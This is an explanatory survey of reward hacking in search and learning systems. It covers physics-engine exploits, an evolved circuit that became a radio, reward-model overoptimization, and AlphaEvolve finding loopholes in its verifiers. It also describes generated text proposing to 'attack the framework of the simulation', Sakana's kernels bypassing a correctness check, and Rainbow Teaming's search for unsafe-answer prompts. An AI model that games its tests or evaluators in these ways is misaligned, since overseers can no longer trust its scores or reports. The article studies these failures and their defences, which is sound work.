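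Baker and colleagues instead left box riding in their published results, and the hiders adapted by locking every box before they built a shelter. This defence was incomplete, and the hiders' reward continued to fall, probably because teams of one or two often didn't have time to lock all the boxes.

The hiders also learned to get rid of a ramp by pushing it through a wall. MuJoCo's approximate contact forces failed to hold the ramp when it met the corner of the area at certain angles. Dharna and colleagues don't say when in training this appeared, and they mention no repair. Seekers could also launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, according to Packt Hub, a technology news site that summarised the researchers' list of surprises.

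The delay before riding appeared matters for testing because someone who stopped training after 200 million games would have seen ramps locked away but no riding, and might have concluded that the environment was sound. All six stages of tactics appeared with randomly placed walls, but only two appeared in the least varied versions without walls. Testing a simulator in a simple, fixed scene can therefore also miss flaws that a richer scene would expose.

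A variant of the game shows how little a penalty may achieve. Baker and colleagues scattered food in a room, rewarded seekers for collecting it and hoped the hiders would build a large fort around it. The hiders instead pushed the seekers into a corner during the preparation phase, when seekers couldn't move by themselves, and walled them in with boxes. The researchers tried three versions of a penalty for hiders who went near the walls:

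| Penalty for hiders near the walls | Training samples before the trick appeared |
|---|---|
| None | 35 billion |
| After the preparation phase | about 70 billion |
| Throughout the game | 140 billion |

With the strictest penalty, the hiders stayed near the middle and used a long box to push the seekers away. The penalties delayed the trick but did not prevent it. Making the seekers immovable during preparation would have fixed the cause.

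AI systems can also exploit the software around a simulator. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about StarCraft II experiments in which rewards were rising and training seemed to be going well, until the researchers watched the games. The agents had learned to leave the region where they controlled their units. The game's built-in computer player then took over and fought competently, and the agents collected the reward. The designers changed the boundary so that the built-in player no longer took over.

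### Circuits tested on real hardware

Testing every candidate on real hardware avoids errors in simulated physics, but the measurements can still be wrong, and the hardware responds to many things that the designers never thought of as inputs.

In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell evolved circuits on a board of programmable switches with plug-in components such as transistors. According to Dharna and colleagues, the goal was an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, at 25,000 cycles per second. Bird and Layzell left out capacitors, which designers normally use to set the timing, to force the search toward unusual solutions. Their score rewarded a frequency close to the target, a steady rhythm and, to give the search somewhere to start, output of any kind.

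One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that used the metal tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplified signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The test measured each circuit for only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, which was too short to reveal the fluctuation. Several longer measurements at different times would have exposed it, and switching off the nearby computers would have shown where the signal came from.

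Adrian Thompson evolved the connections on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose wiring can change after manufacture, to tell a high-frequency square wave from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations, the search produced a circuit that separated the two perfectly. But the circuit worked only at the temperatures found in the laboratory, and it relied on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. When Thompson disabled parts that had no connection to the main circuit, performance got worse. Lehman and colleagues, who include the case in their collection, attribute this to subtle electromagnetic coupling between the parts.

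Every test in Thompson's search used the same chip under similar conditions, so the score couldn't distinguish a circuit that works in general from one that works only on that chip or under those conditions. Testing each candidate on several chips and at several temperatures would have shown the difference, but with five chips and three temperatures, each candidate would need 15 tests instead of one.

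### The surroundings are part of the test

Cutting the network connection would not have stopped the radio, because the signals came through the air. Bird and Layzell concluded that a search on unconstrained hardware may use any physical property that affects the circuit, anywhere in "the entire evolutionary environment". Isolation for a physical test therefore has to cover everything that can influence the measurement, including equipment from other people's experiments.

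A metal enclosure can keep radio signals from affecting a circuit under test. Temperature can't be blocked in the same way, since a chip always has some temperature. Holding it constant makes matters worse, because a circuit can depend on a constant temperature just as it can on a constant supply voltage. Influences that the designers can't remove should vary between tests, so that a candidate that relies on one particular value loses points.

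Isolation also removes some of what makes physical search interesting. Bird and Layzell write, in an abstract reproduced in FoAM's *adaptive machines*, that their radio is only the second device they know of whose sensors arose in a way comparable to natural evolution, after Gordon Pask's electrochemical "ear". They argue that such processes are hard to simulate. A simulator of the circuit board alone would have contained no computers or radio waves, so the search could not have found the exploit or the new sensor.

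Physical tests can also damage equipment. Lehman calls simulation a protective buffer, since reward hacking there wastes little more than time and effort. On a real robot, even a small change to a safe controller can make the robot fall and break. Such a controller needs a limit that it can't alter, such as a cap on motor current or a mechanical stop, just as the circle program that filled the disk did.

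Disabling a part doesn't always disable what it does, so such limits need testing. In an experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, researchers prevented a robot arm from opening and closing its gripper, and expected it to push a small box around clumsily. The search found movements that struck the box in a way that forced the fingers open. The arm then held the box firmly and could carry it around.

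### How much the anecdotes prove

Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on digital evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published a selection of 32 anecdotes, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. It includes valid surprises, such as the elbow gait and resemblances to living things, as well as exploits. Nobody counted the searches that ran without incident, so the collection can't show whether there were thirty cases in 1,000 searches, which would be a serious problem, or thirty in a million, which would be a curiosity.

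Many cases never appear in print because researchers usually fix a faulty score before running the experiment they publish. Lehman suggests that this may lead the field to underestimate reward hacking. The selection of striking stories has the opposite effect, and there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

Dharna and colleagues' 2026 collection extends the pattern to reinforcement learning, language models and image generation. Of its 26 accounts, 16 are newly documented and come from the scientists involved. It mostly leaves out tests staged to provoke bad behaviour, so its cases are closer to ordinary research. However, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune co-wrote both this collection and the earlier one, and the second is presented as a sequel to the first, so it isn't an independent check.

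Stories can also become simpler as people retell them. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders who ran away would always win. According to Packt Hub's summary of the researchers' list, hiders learned this "in rare cases". Both can be true if hiders learned the trick in few runs and it never failed after that, but a reader of the first account alone would think it more common than it was. In *emergent tool use*, OpenAI's post accompanying the hide-and-seek paper, the researchers say that agents exploit environments in unintended ways "quite often", but give no figure.

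The evidence about causes is better, particularly where researchers fixed a flaw and reran the search. Sims's creatures moved realistically after he fixed the simulator, which supports his diagnosis. The causes are less certain in the hardware cases. Bird and Layzell write only that some circuits "seem" to have amplified radio signals. Thompson's test shows that the disconnected parts affected his circuit, but not how.

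Lehman and colleagues propose surveying researchers about how often their searches surprise them. This would give a first estimate, though it would depend on memory and on what each person considers surprising. A laboratory could get a more reliable figure by logging every search it runs and any flaw found in the simulator or test equipment, and by including searches that revealed no flaws in the count.

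## Errors in learned models used to judge designs

Many design problems have no simulator, or only one that is too slow to run on every candidate. In these cases, designers often train a model on past measurements or ratings and use its predictions as scores. The model can be badly wrong about candidates unlike those in its training data, and a search for high scores tends to move toward those candidates.

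### Accurate near the data

Suppose the top speed of a walking robot, in metres per second, is 2*x* − *x*², where *x* is the length of its legs in metres. Researchers who don't know this formula measure robots with legs of up to half a metre, where the curve is nearly straight, and fit the line 1.5*x* + 0.04. Within that range, the line is never off by more than about 0.04. If a search can choose legs of up to 2 metres, it will propose 2-metre legs, because the line predicts the highest speed there, about 3 metres per second. A real robot with 2-metre legs wouldn't move at all. The fastest robot would have 1-metre legs. Checking the line on more short-legged robots would not reveal the problem.

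When designs have hundreds of dimensions, a search has many more ways to leave the region covered by the model's training data. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) describes problems in which the valid designs form a thin sheet inside a much larger space of possible inputs. If the model overestimates scores just off the sheet, it draws the search toward designs that don't work. The optimizer's curse inflates the winning design's score even when the model's errors are equally large everywhere, but here the errors also grow as the search proceeds.

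### Monsters that stopped firing

A learned model can replace a whole simulator. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built such a model for a scene from the video game Doom in which an agent dodges fireballs. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and used them to train two neural networks, one to compress each frame into 64 numbers and another to predict the next compressed frame and whether the agent had died. An evolutionary search then trained a small controller entirely inside this learned game. The score was the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average of 750 in the real game counted as solving the task.

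In early experiments, the agent learned to move in a way that kept the model's monsters from firing at all during some games. When a fireball did begin to form, certain movements made it vanish, though the real game has no such rule. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the agent reached situations far from the recorded games, where the model's predictions were wrong. The controller could also read the second network's internal memory, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

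They addressed this by making the learned game more random. Raising a setting called temperature makes the predicted next frame vary more, so a trick that needs one precise response becomes unreliable.

| Temperature | Average survival in the learned game | Average survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
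| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moves at random survives 210 steps in the real game, so the two agents with nearly perfect scores in the learned game had learned nothing useful. At the lowest temperature, the model also has too little randomness to reach the state in which a fireball forms, so the monsters never fire, whatever the agent does.

Scores in the learned game fall steadily as the temperature rises, so Ha and Schmidhuber needed the real game, which was easy to run, to show that 1.15 is the best setting. For harder tasks, they propose collecting new games with the trained agent and retraining the model on them, which gives the model data from the situations the search reaches.

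### How far to trust a reward model

For language models, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the true reward changes as a search optimizes a learned reward more strongly. Human ratings were too expensive for this, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human raters. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's choices between pairs of answers. They then selected answers by the proxy's score and checked them with the large model.

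They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the new policy *π* and the starting policy *π*₀:

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The sum runs over all possible answers *y*. If the starting policy gives some answer one time in 100 and the new policy always gives it, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. Best-of-*n* selection generates *n* answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

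With *d* as the square root of the divergence, the true reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where RL stands for reinforcement learning, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b*, with a height of *a*²/4*b*. Take *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, which are round numbers for illustration and not measured values:

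| Answers to choose from | *d* | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The proxy's score rises in every row of this table, but the top-scoring answer out of 22,000 is about as good as the top-scoring answer out of six, and the top-scoring answer out of 24 million is no better than one picked at random. Gao and colleagues chose their formula after seeing data up to *n* = 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested it up to 60,000. The last row of the table lies far beyond that range.

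The curve averages over many questions, and results for single questions are much less regular. One policy was asked, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten of its answers, the proxy scored a sponge highest. Among 100, the top answer was a description of a tornado. The proxy's score for the top answer rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the large model's score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000, the proxy's top answer was a pothole, which the large model scored slightly above the sponge.

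For reinforcement learning, the peak is at log *d* = *a*/*b* − 1. It moves much further from the starting policy to gain the same reward, so a given *d* doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation for both methods. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, they looked much more alike. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but not the true reward, and its effect was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

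Independent, normally distributed errors only make the gain in true reward smaller than the gain in score, so they can't explain the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the *b* term mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep giving them higher scores even after extra length stops helping. Larger reward models had smaller values of *b*, which fits this explanation.

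### What later work changed

Some methods train the language model directly on people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. The reinforcement learning formula fit the results with half the error of a simpler quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse, so length was at most one of several features that the models overrated.

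Gao and colleagues found that more training data helped but could not fit a clean rule to it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*, and the designers have *M* comparisons between pairs of answers. If a policy may diverge from its starting point by at most *K*, its average gain is at most

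$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *p* is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The first limit grows in proportion to √*K*, which is Gao and colleagues' *d*, and so matches the early rise of their curves. The second means that searching further than about log(*pM*) gains little, whatever the method.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true judge and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward that each proxy reached grew roughly as √log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons. This formula explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation, though plain log *M* fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. Under an exact √log *M* rule, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the peak by only 41 percent. The rule still needs testing with human ratings and with policies trained by reinforcement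 learning, because the experiment used neither.

The proof that this limit is nearly reachable uses the best estimate that the comparisons allow as its proxy. With that proxy, the true reward levels off but never falls, however far the search goes. This suggests that scarce data explains the ceiling, while the fall comes from how trained models score answers they have no data on.

### Proteins chosen because a model rates them highly

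Protein designers face the same problem when they measure some sequences in the laboratory, train a predictor on the results and search for sequences with high predictions. The predictor was accurate on sequences chosen without it, but the designers now use it to evaluate sequences that the search chose because the predictor rated them highly.

Trabucco and colleagues change how the predictor guesses away from its data. During training, their method starts from known designs and takes 50 small steps in whichever direction raises the current prediction most. This procedure, called gradient ascent, is also how the final search will work, so it leads to the designs that the search is likely to overrate. Training then minimises

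$$\alpha\Big(E_{x\sim\mu}[\hat f(x)]-E_{x\sim D}[\hat f(x)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,E_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[(\hat f(x)-y)^2\big]$$

where *f̂* is the predictor, *D* the measured data and *μ* the designs found by climbing. The last term is the ordinary fit to the measurements *y*. The bracket lowers predictions for the climbed designs and raises them for the measured ones, so that leaving the data no longer looks attractive by default. If *α* is too small, the overestimates survive, and if it is too large, the search never leaves the known designs.

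Trabucco and colleagues prove that with a large enough *α*, the average prediction for designs the search reaches is no higher than their average true score. The proof assumes that the true score changes smoothly, that the neural network behaves like an idealised one, and that the search takes no more steps than the training did. The guarantee covers only the average, so the predictor can still overrate individual designs.

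Conservative objective models matched or beat the other methods on four of seven benchmark tasks, when each method was judged by the best of its 128 proposed designs. Their average score was 0.985 on a normalised scale, against 0.852 for the next best method. The results for biological sequences were weaker. The models scored 0.864 on a fluorescent protein, the same as gradient ascent on an ordinary predictor, and 0.945 on eight-letter DNA sequences, against 0.977 for gradient ascent. The advantage was clearest for robots. When the task was to design the body of a walking robot called Ant, the median proposal scored 0.519, against 0.134 for gradient ascent. The penalty probably helps most where gradient ascent quickly leads to broken designs, and it can lower scores where the ordinary predictor was already right.

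On three of the seven tasks, including the protein task, the "true" score came from another trained model. A protein that both models wrongly scored highly would have counted as a success.

### A range instead of a single prediction

Designers can also keep the predictor unchanged and calculate how far to trust its predictions. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) adapts a method that turns a prediction into a range of plausible values.

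In the ordinary version, suppose a laboratory has measured 99 sequences and draws one more in the same way. For each of the 100 sequences, the method trains a model on the other 99 and records the error of its prediction. The new sequence's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so there is a 90 percent chance that it is among the 90 smallest. The new sequence's true value is unknown, so the method tries every possible value, and those that would put its error among the 90 smallest form the range.

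This argument fails for a designed sequence, because the search didn't draw it in the same way as the others. Fannjiang and colleagues call this situation feedback covariate shift: the training data influence which sequences come next, while the relation between a sequence and its measured value stays the same. They correct for it by giving each sequence *x* a weight proportional to

$$v(x)=\frac{\text{probability that the search proposes } x}{\text{probability that } x \text{ enters the training data}}$$

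The method gives more weight to errors on the kind of sequence that the search favours. The probabilities in the numerators of these weights depend on the training data, so the method recalculates them for each sequence as if that sequence were the new one.

With these weights, the range contains the measured value at least 90 percent of the time, for any type of predictor and any amount of data. That figure is an average over repetitions of the whole process, from collecting data to designing a sequence, and doesn't apply to any individual protein. The designers must also know both probabilities, at least to a good approximation, and the search must propose only sequences that could have appeared in the training data. If the training sequences vary only at the same 13 positions, the method can't give a range for a sequence with a change at a fourteenth.

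The ranges widen as the search moves away from the data. If the new design carries more than a tenth of the total weight, the 90 percent range includes every possible value. Such a range can't help anyone choose a design, but it shows that the prediction has no support.

Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. Another laboratory had already measured the brightness of all 8,192 combinations, so they had a laboratory value for every design, to which they added simulated measurement noise. They trained predictors on 96 to 384 random sequences and varied how strongly the search favoured sequences predicted to be bright. At the strongest setting, a sequence predicted to be half a unit brighter was about 20 times as likely to be proposed. They recommend comparing the ranges across settings and choosing one that combines high predictions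 with acceptable uncertainty. This choice is another selection step, which the guarantee for a single setting doesn't cover.

This is better evidence than a benchmark in which one model checks another. But the search could only propose variants that somebody had already measured, so the experiment doesn't show how the method performs on a newly made protein.

### Language models as judges

Language models can judge qualities that are hard to put in a formula, such as which skills a programming puzzle requires. When another language model writes the candidates, the judge may read both each candidate and a description of it.

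Errors in a learned model caused trouble in *ACES* (2023), a search for varied and difficult programming puzzles. Each cell of its archive stands for a combination of programming skills. The search picks a target cell, shows a language model some puzzles from neighbouring cells and asks it for a new puzzle. If the search never finds a solution, it discards the puzzle. Otherwise, a labelling model decides which skills the puzzle involves, and so which cell it belongs in.

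Dharna and colleagues report that the generating model wrote comments that misstated the skills in its puzzles, and that these comments misled the labelling model. A false label can put an ordinary puzzle into an empty cell, where it has no competition, and make the archive look more varied than it is. The archive also supplies the examples for later prompts, so misleading comments could spread through those prompts. The researchers fixed the problem by showing the labelling model only the code.

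Like Bérczi's removal of the step counter, this took away an input the judge didn't need. But the generating model still writes the code, and its function and variable names can mislead the judge in the same way. A puzzle can also contain a few lines that seem to use a skill without needing it. Having people label a sample of the puzzles would show how often this happens.

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) describes a search for prompts that lead a language model to give unsafe answers, so that its developers can find weaknesses and train against them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* lists the three parts a user has to supply: the features that define the archive (such as the type of risk), a way to alter prompts, and a preference model that decides whether a new prompt replaces the one in its cell.

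The researchers compared two preference models. One was Llama Guard, a safety classifier, which scored each answer by its estimated probability of being unsafe. The search soon reached the maximum score of 1.0, after which few new prompts entered the archive, and the researchers judged the prompts to be of lower quality. The other, their default, was a language model that compared the old and new prompts directly. With this model, the archive kept changing even after successful prompts had filled it.

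These results show that the score reached its ceiling, not that the classifier was wrong about the answers it rated 1.0. Once a prompt has the maximum score, no other prompt can beat it, so the score no longer distinguishes a barely successful prompt from an excellent one. Direct comparison removes the ceiling, but the judge is still a learned model with errors of its own. Continued changes to the archive are weak evidence of improvement, because a judge that chose prompts at random would also keep changing it. A better test would be to have people compare early and late prompts without knowing which are which.

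## Flaws in the code that scores generated programs

A generated program has to run before it can be scored, unlike a robot body or a protein sequence, which is a description that the evaluator only has to read. The program often runs on the same machine as the harness that scores it, where it may be able to read the harness's files, share its memory or change the code that calculates the score.

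The resulting flaws fall into four kinds:

- A check on the output is too loose, so wrong answers pass.
- The verifier, the part of the evaluator that decides whether an answer is valid, uses an approximation that fails for some candidates.
- The correct answers sit somewhere the program can read them.
- The program can alter the scoring code or the records it depends on.

Isolation can protect stored answers and scoring code, but it can't fix a loose check or a bad approximation.

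### From one function to a whole file

In both FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites earlier programs and a harness scores the results. According to a comparison by AlphaEvolve's developers, which Georgiev and colleagues reproduce, FunSearch evolves a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines, and each test must finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can rewrite a file of several hundred lines in any programming language, and its tests can run for hours on many processors. It also gives the model more feedback from earlier tests and needs only thousands of samples, while FunSearch used millions.

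The system that generates fewer samples has fewer chances to hit a flaw by accident. But each of its samples is a larger and better-informed change, so the sample count alone doesn't show which system is more likely to find an exploit.

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known result in 23 cases, matched it in 36, and did worse in the rest. The researchers also saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search found loopholes in the problem setup instead of genuine solutions. They attribute it to causes including checks at sample points and cheap language models that give unreliable answers. They don't say how many of the 67 problems were affected.

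### Checks that ask for too little

Terence Tao, one of the four researchers, wrote in a November 2025 blog post, *math discovery at scale*, that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in their verification code. One task asked for a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. The first verifier accepted distances that were only approximately equal. Four corners close together all count as equally far from any distant corner under this rule, so a polygon whose eight corners form two tight clusters of four can pass. Requiring exact equality prevents this. A minimum distance between corners would rule out the clusters, though it might also exclude some valid polygons.

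For a different problem about points in a plane, Georgiev and colleagues wrote code that gave a score of negative infinity to any arrangement where two points were too close together or three points formed too small a triangle. This may reject a few good arrangements, but it avoids cases where rounding errors would decide the result.

A verifier can also test too few inputs. One problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover an *n* × *n* grid while leaving exactly one square bare in each row and column. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a program that works for every *n*, but scored it only on values of *n* that are perfect squares, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for all perfect squares, but one such program was only sometimes optimal on other grid sizes. The score did not reward programs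 for handling those sizes well. Georgiev and colleagues knew about the restriction and reported it, but a perfect score alone would not have revealed the problem.

### Between the sample points

Many mathematical conditions must hold at infinitely many points, and a computer can test only finitely many of them one by one. Suppose a task asks for a wave that never drops below zero and has the lowest possible average height. Let the candidates be

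$$f(x)=c+\cos(20\pi x),\qquad 0\le x\le 1$$

The cosine averages zero over this range, so the average height is *c*, which the search minimizes. The cosine falls as low as −1, so *c* must be at least 1 for the answer to be valid.

Now suppose the verifier tests the wave only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The cosine equals 1 at all of these points, so the verifier computes a height of *c* + 1 each time and accepts any *c* down to −1. The search will settle on *c* = −1, which gives a wave that touches zero at the eleven sample points and is negative everywhere else, reaching −2 halfway between them.

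Testing every hundredth instead of every tenth exposes this wave. But if the search can also choose the frequency, a wave with ten times the frequency passes the finer test for the same reason. No fixed set of sample points is enough when candidates can vary arbitrarily quickly between them.

A limit on the slope solves the problem. If the wave never rises or falls faster than *L*, and the sample points are *h* apart, then no point is more than *h*/2 from a sample, and

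$$\min_{x} f(x)\;\ge\;\min_k f(x_k)-\frac{Lh}{2}$$

For the example, *L* is 20π, or about 63. With samples a tenth apart, the verifier must require a height of at least 3.14 at each sample, so *c* must be at least 2.14, which is safe but stricter than necessary. With samples a thousandth apart, the required height falls to about 0.03, and the verifier accepts any *c* above about 1.03. The verifier must compute *L* itself, because a value supplied by the candidate could be wrong.

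Interval arithmetic achieves the same thing without a separate slope limit. The verifier calculates a range that is certain to contain every value of *f* over a stretch of the line, instead of calculating *f* at one point. For example, between 0.04 and 0.06 the cosine lies between −1 and −0.81, so *f* lies between *c* − 1 and *c* − 0.81. If *c* is below 0.81, the wave is certainly negative there. If *c* is between 0.81 and 1, the lower end of the range is still below zero, so the verifier does not approve the wave. The verifier covers the whole line with such stretches, leaving no gaps.

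Georgiev and colleagues ran into a flaw of this general type on the first problem they attempted. The task was to find a function *f* that makes the following ratio as large as possible:

$$\frac{\min_{0\le t\le 1}\int f(x)\,f(x+t)\,dx}{\left(\int |f(x)|\,dx\right)^2}$$

The numerator measures how much the function overlaps with a shifted copy of itself, at the shift where they overlap least. Mathematicians had already proved that no function can score above 0.411. The scoring code estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. Every run eventually produced a highly irregular function that the code integrated wrongly and gave an impossibly high score.

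A proven limit such as 0.411 helps catch scoring errors, but only those large enough to push a score above it. The best known function scored about 0.37, so a flaw that raised a mediocre function's score to 0.40 would have looked like a discovery.

Georgiev and colleagues write that if they tried again, they would allow only bounded step functions, which are flat over intervals of a fixed width. When a step function slides across a copy of itself, the overlap changes linearly until the steps line up again. If the range of shifts is a whole number of steps, the smallest overlap must occur at a shift of a whole number of steps, so checking those shifts is enough. The integrals also become ordinary sums. The same format worked in a closely related problem, where AlphaEvolve lowered the best known upper bound from 1.50992 to 1.5032.

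### Exact arithmetic and proof

Rounding can cause errors even when a verifier checks every relevant case. In ordinary computer arithmetic, three times 0.1 comes out slightly larger than 0.3, so a program that tests whether the point (0.1, 0.3) lies on the line *y* = 3*x* wrongly rejects it. With a tolerance, the program accepts this point but also accepts some points that are not on the line. Storing the numbers as the fractions 1/10 and 3/10 gives the correct result without a tolerance.

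Georgiev and colleagues had to test whether points lie on lines for a problem about how many points can lie on how many lines. They made every test exact by allowing only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. Some arrangements of points and lines can't exist on a whole-number grid, so the search could never find them.

Exact arithmetic is also slow. For another problem, the researchers compared a fast verifier that used ordinary rounded arithmetic with a slower, more reliable one that used fractions. They call the fast one "leaky". A search can use the fast verifier for most candidates and the exact one only for the few that score best, but it then concentrates on candidates that the fast verifier scores too highly.

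A verifier can safely accept an approximate answer if a proof guarantees that an exact one exists. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised the best known lower bound in eleven dimensions from 592 to 593. The verifier added up the overlaps between spheres, and rounding usually kept the total slightly above zero. Once the total was below about 10⁻²⁰, the researchers could use a mathematical result to prove that a small adjustment would remove the overlaps entirely.

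A verifier can also be designed so that its errors never raise a candidate's score. The moving sofa problem asks for the largest shape that can pass around a corner, and Georgiev and colleagues tried a three-dimensional version with two turns. AlphaEvolve proposed only the path. The scoring code then started with a shape that filled the corridor and cut away every part that would leave the corridor along the way. The researchers smoothed the path into very small movements, divided the shape into cells and counted only the cells that stayed inside throughout. This gave a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier designs. They estimate that the true volume is 1.84, about 0.03 higher, but rounding errors can't invalidate the lower figure.

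Formal proof goes further, because it can cover infinitely many cases. One group of problems asks for small sets of points that contain a line in every direction, in a grid of *p* × *p* × *p* points whose coordinates wrap around, where *p* is a prime number. The verifier could test each program on many primes but never on all of them. One construction works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and has at most

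$$\tfrac14p^3+\tfrac78p^2-\tfrac18$$

points, which for *p* = 13 means 697 of the 2,197 points in the grid. To confirm results like this, the researchers asked Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, to derive a formula and a proof, and compared the formula with the sizes they had counted. In one instance they also used AlphaProof, another Google system, to turn the argument into a proof that the Lean proof checker could verify line by line.

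That last step worked only when the proof was fairly simple and Lean's mathematical library already contained everything it needed. In four dimensions, the proofs were too hard for AlphaProof, and there was no exact formula to compare with the counts, so the researchers checked the arguments by hand. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* likewise accepts as a safeguard either a computation that confirms correctness without human involvement or an expert who certifies it.

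An unexpected score may also mean that the researchers were wrong. Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly which pairs of constants made an inequality about polynomials true. They asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that would rule out all other pairs, but it failed to rule out some of them. When the researchers examined its best polynomials, they realised they had overlooked a consequence of one of their own conditions. They proposed two sharper inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

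### Answers within the program's reach

In an experiment that Georgiev and colleagues describe as somewhat artificial, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that had to identify a hidden mathematical function. A program could pay to see the function's value at a point, or pay more to ask a simple question of a language model that knew the function. The researchers instructed the model never to reveal the function. But scoring one program took hundreds of these questions, so they used a very cheap model, which sometimes mentioned the function while explaining its answer. The best programs were soon those that got the model to reveal the function most quickly.

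The design relied on an instruction to keep the secret. The researchers replaced the instruction with code that accepted only "yes" or "no" from the model and turned anything else into "yes", so an answer could not contain a formula. This didn't make the answers more accurate, and the cheap model was often wrong about complicated functions.

A second experiment shows that even a perfect score can hide such a flaw. AlphaEvolve had to find the best of three prizes by questioning three guards played by cheap language models. One guard always lies, one always tells the truth, and one tells the truth only about a particular door. Within minutes, the search found questions that guarantee the top prize of $110 if the guards follow their rules. But the program averaged only $83, because the models couldn't reliably follow the logic of the questions.

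The first improvements came from programs that worded the questions more clearly, which raised the average to $94. Later programs used wording that made the models abandon their roles as guards, and the average reached $110. A correct solution would earn exactly the same amount with competent guards, so the exploit could not be detected from the score. It was visible in the text that AlphaEvolve's model wrote alongside the programs, which proposed to "attack the framework of the simulation itself". The exploit would not have worked on guards written as ordinary code, with questions in a fixed logical notation.

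A more consequential case is the AI CUDA Engineer, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI published in February 2025. It used language models and an evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs that do heavy arithmetic on Nvidia's graphics chips. Each kernel was supposed to give the same output as the standard version in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, and the search favoured the fastest. Sakana AI claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than common PyTorch operations.

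People outside Sakana AI soon tested the code, and one found that it ran three times slower where the company had claimed a speed-up. The company then acknowledged that a flaw in how its evaluation code handled memory had let some kernels bypass the correctness check. It said it had strengthened the evaluation code and would revise its paper.

Scoring programs on speed is risky when the correctness check is weak, because a program runs fastest when it skips the work. A harness can reduce the risk by keeping the reference answer in a separate process and overwriting the output memory before each run, so that the memory holds a correct answer only if the kernel writes one. It can also calculate the fastest time physically possible on the chip and treat anything faster as an error, much as the 0.411 limit identifies impossible functions.

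### A program that rewrites itself

In the searches described so far, the candidate and the search are separate programs. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, is a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with test scores.

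The candidates are coding agents, programs that let a fixed language model read, write and run code. The archive starts with one simple agent that has a tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the search picks a parent, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring, though every agent has some chance of being picked. The parent examines the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The harness then tests the new agent on programming tasks. If the agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. The agents can't change the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

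The search ran for 80 rounds over about two weeks. The best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of problems in real Python projects, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks that guided the search and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full set.

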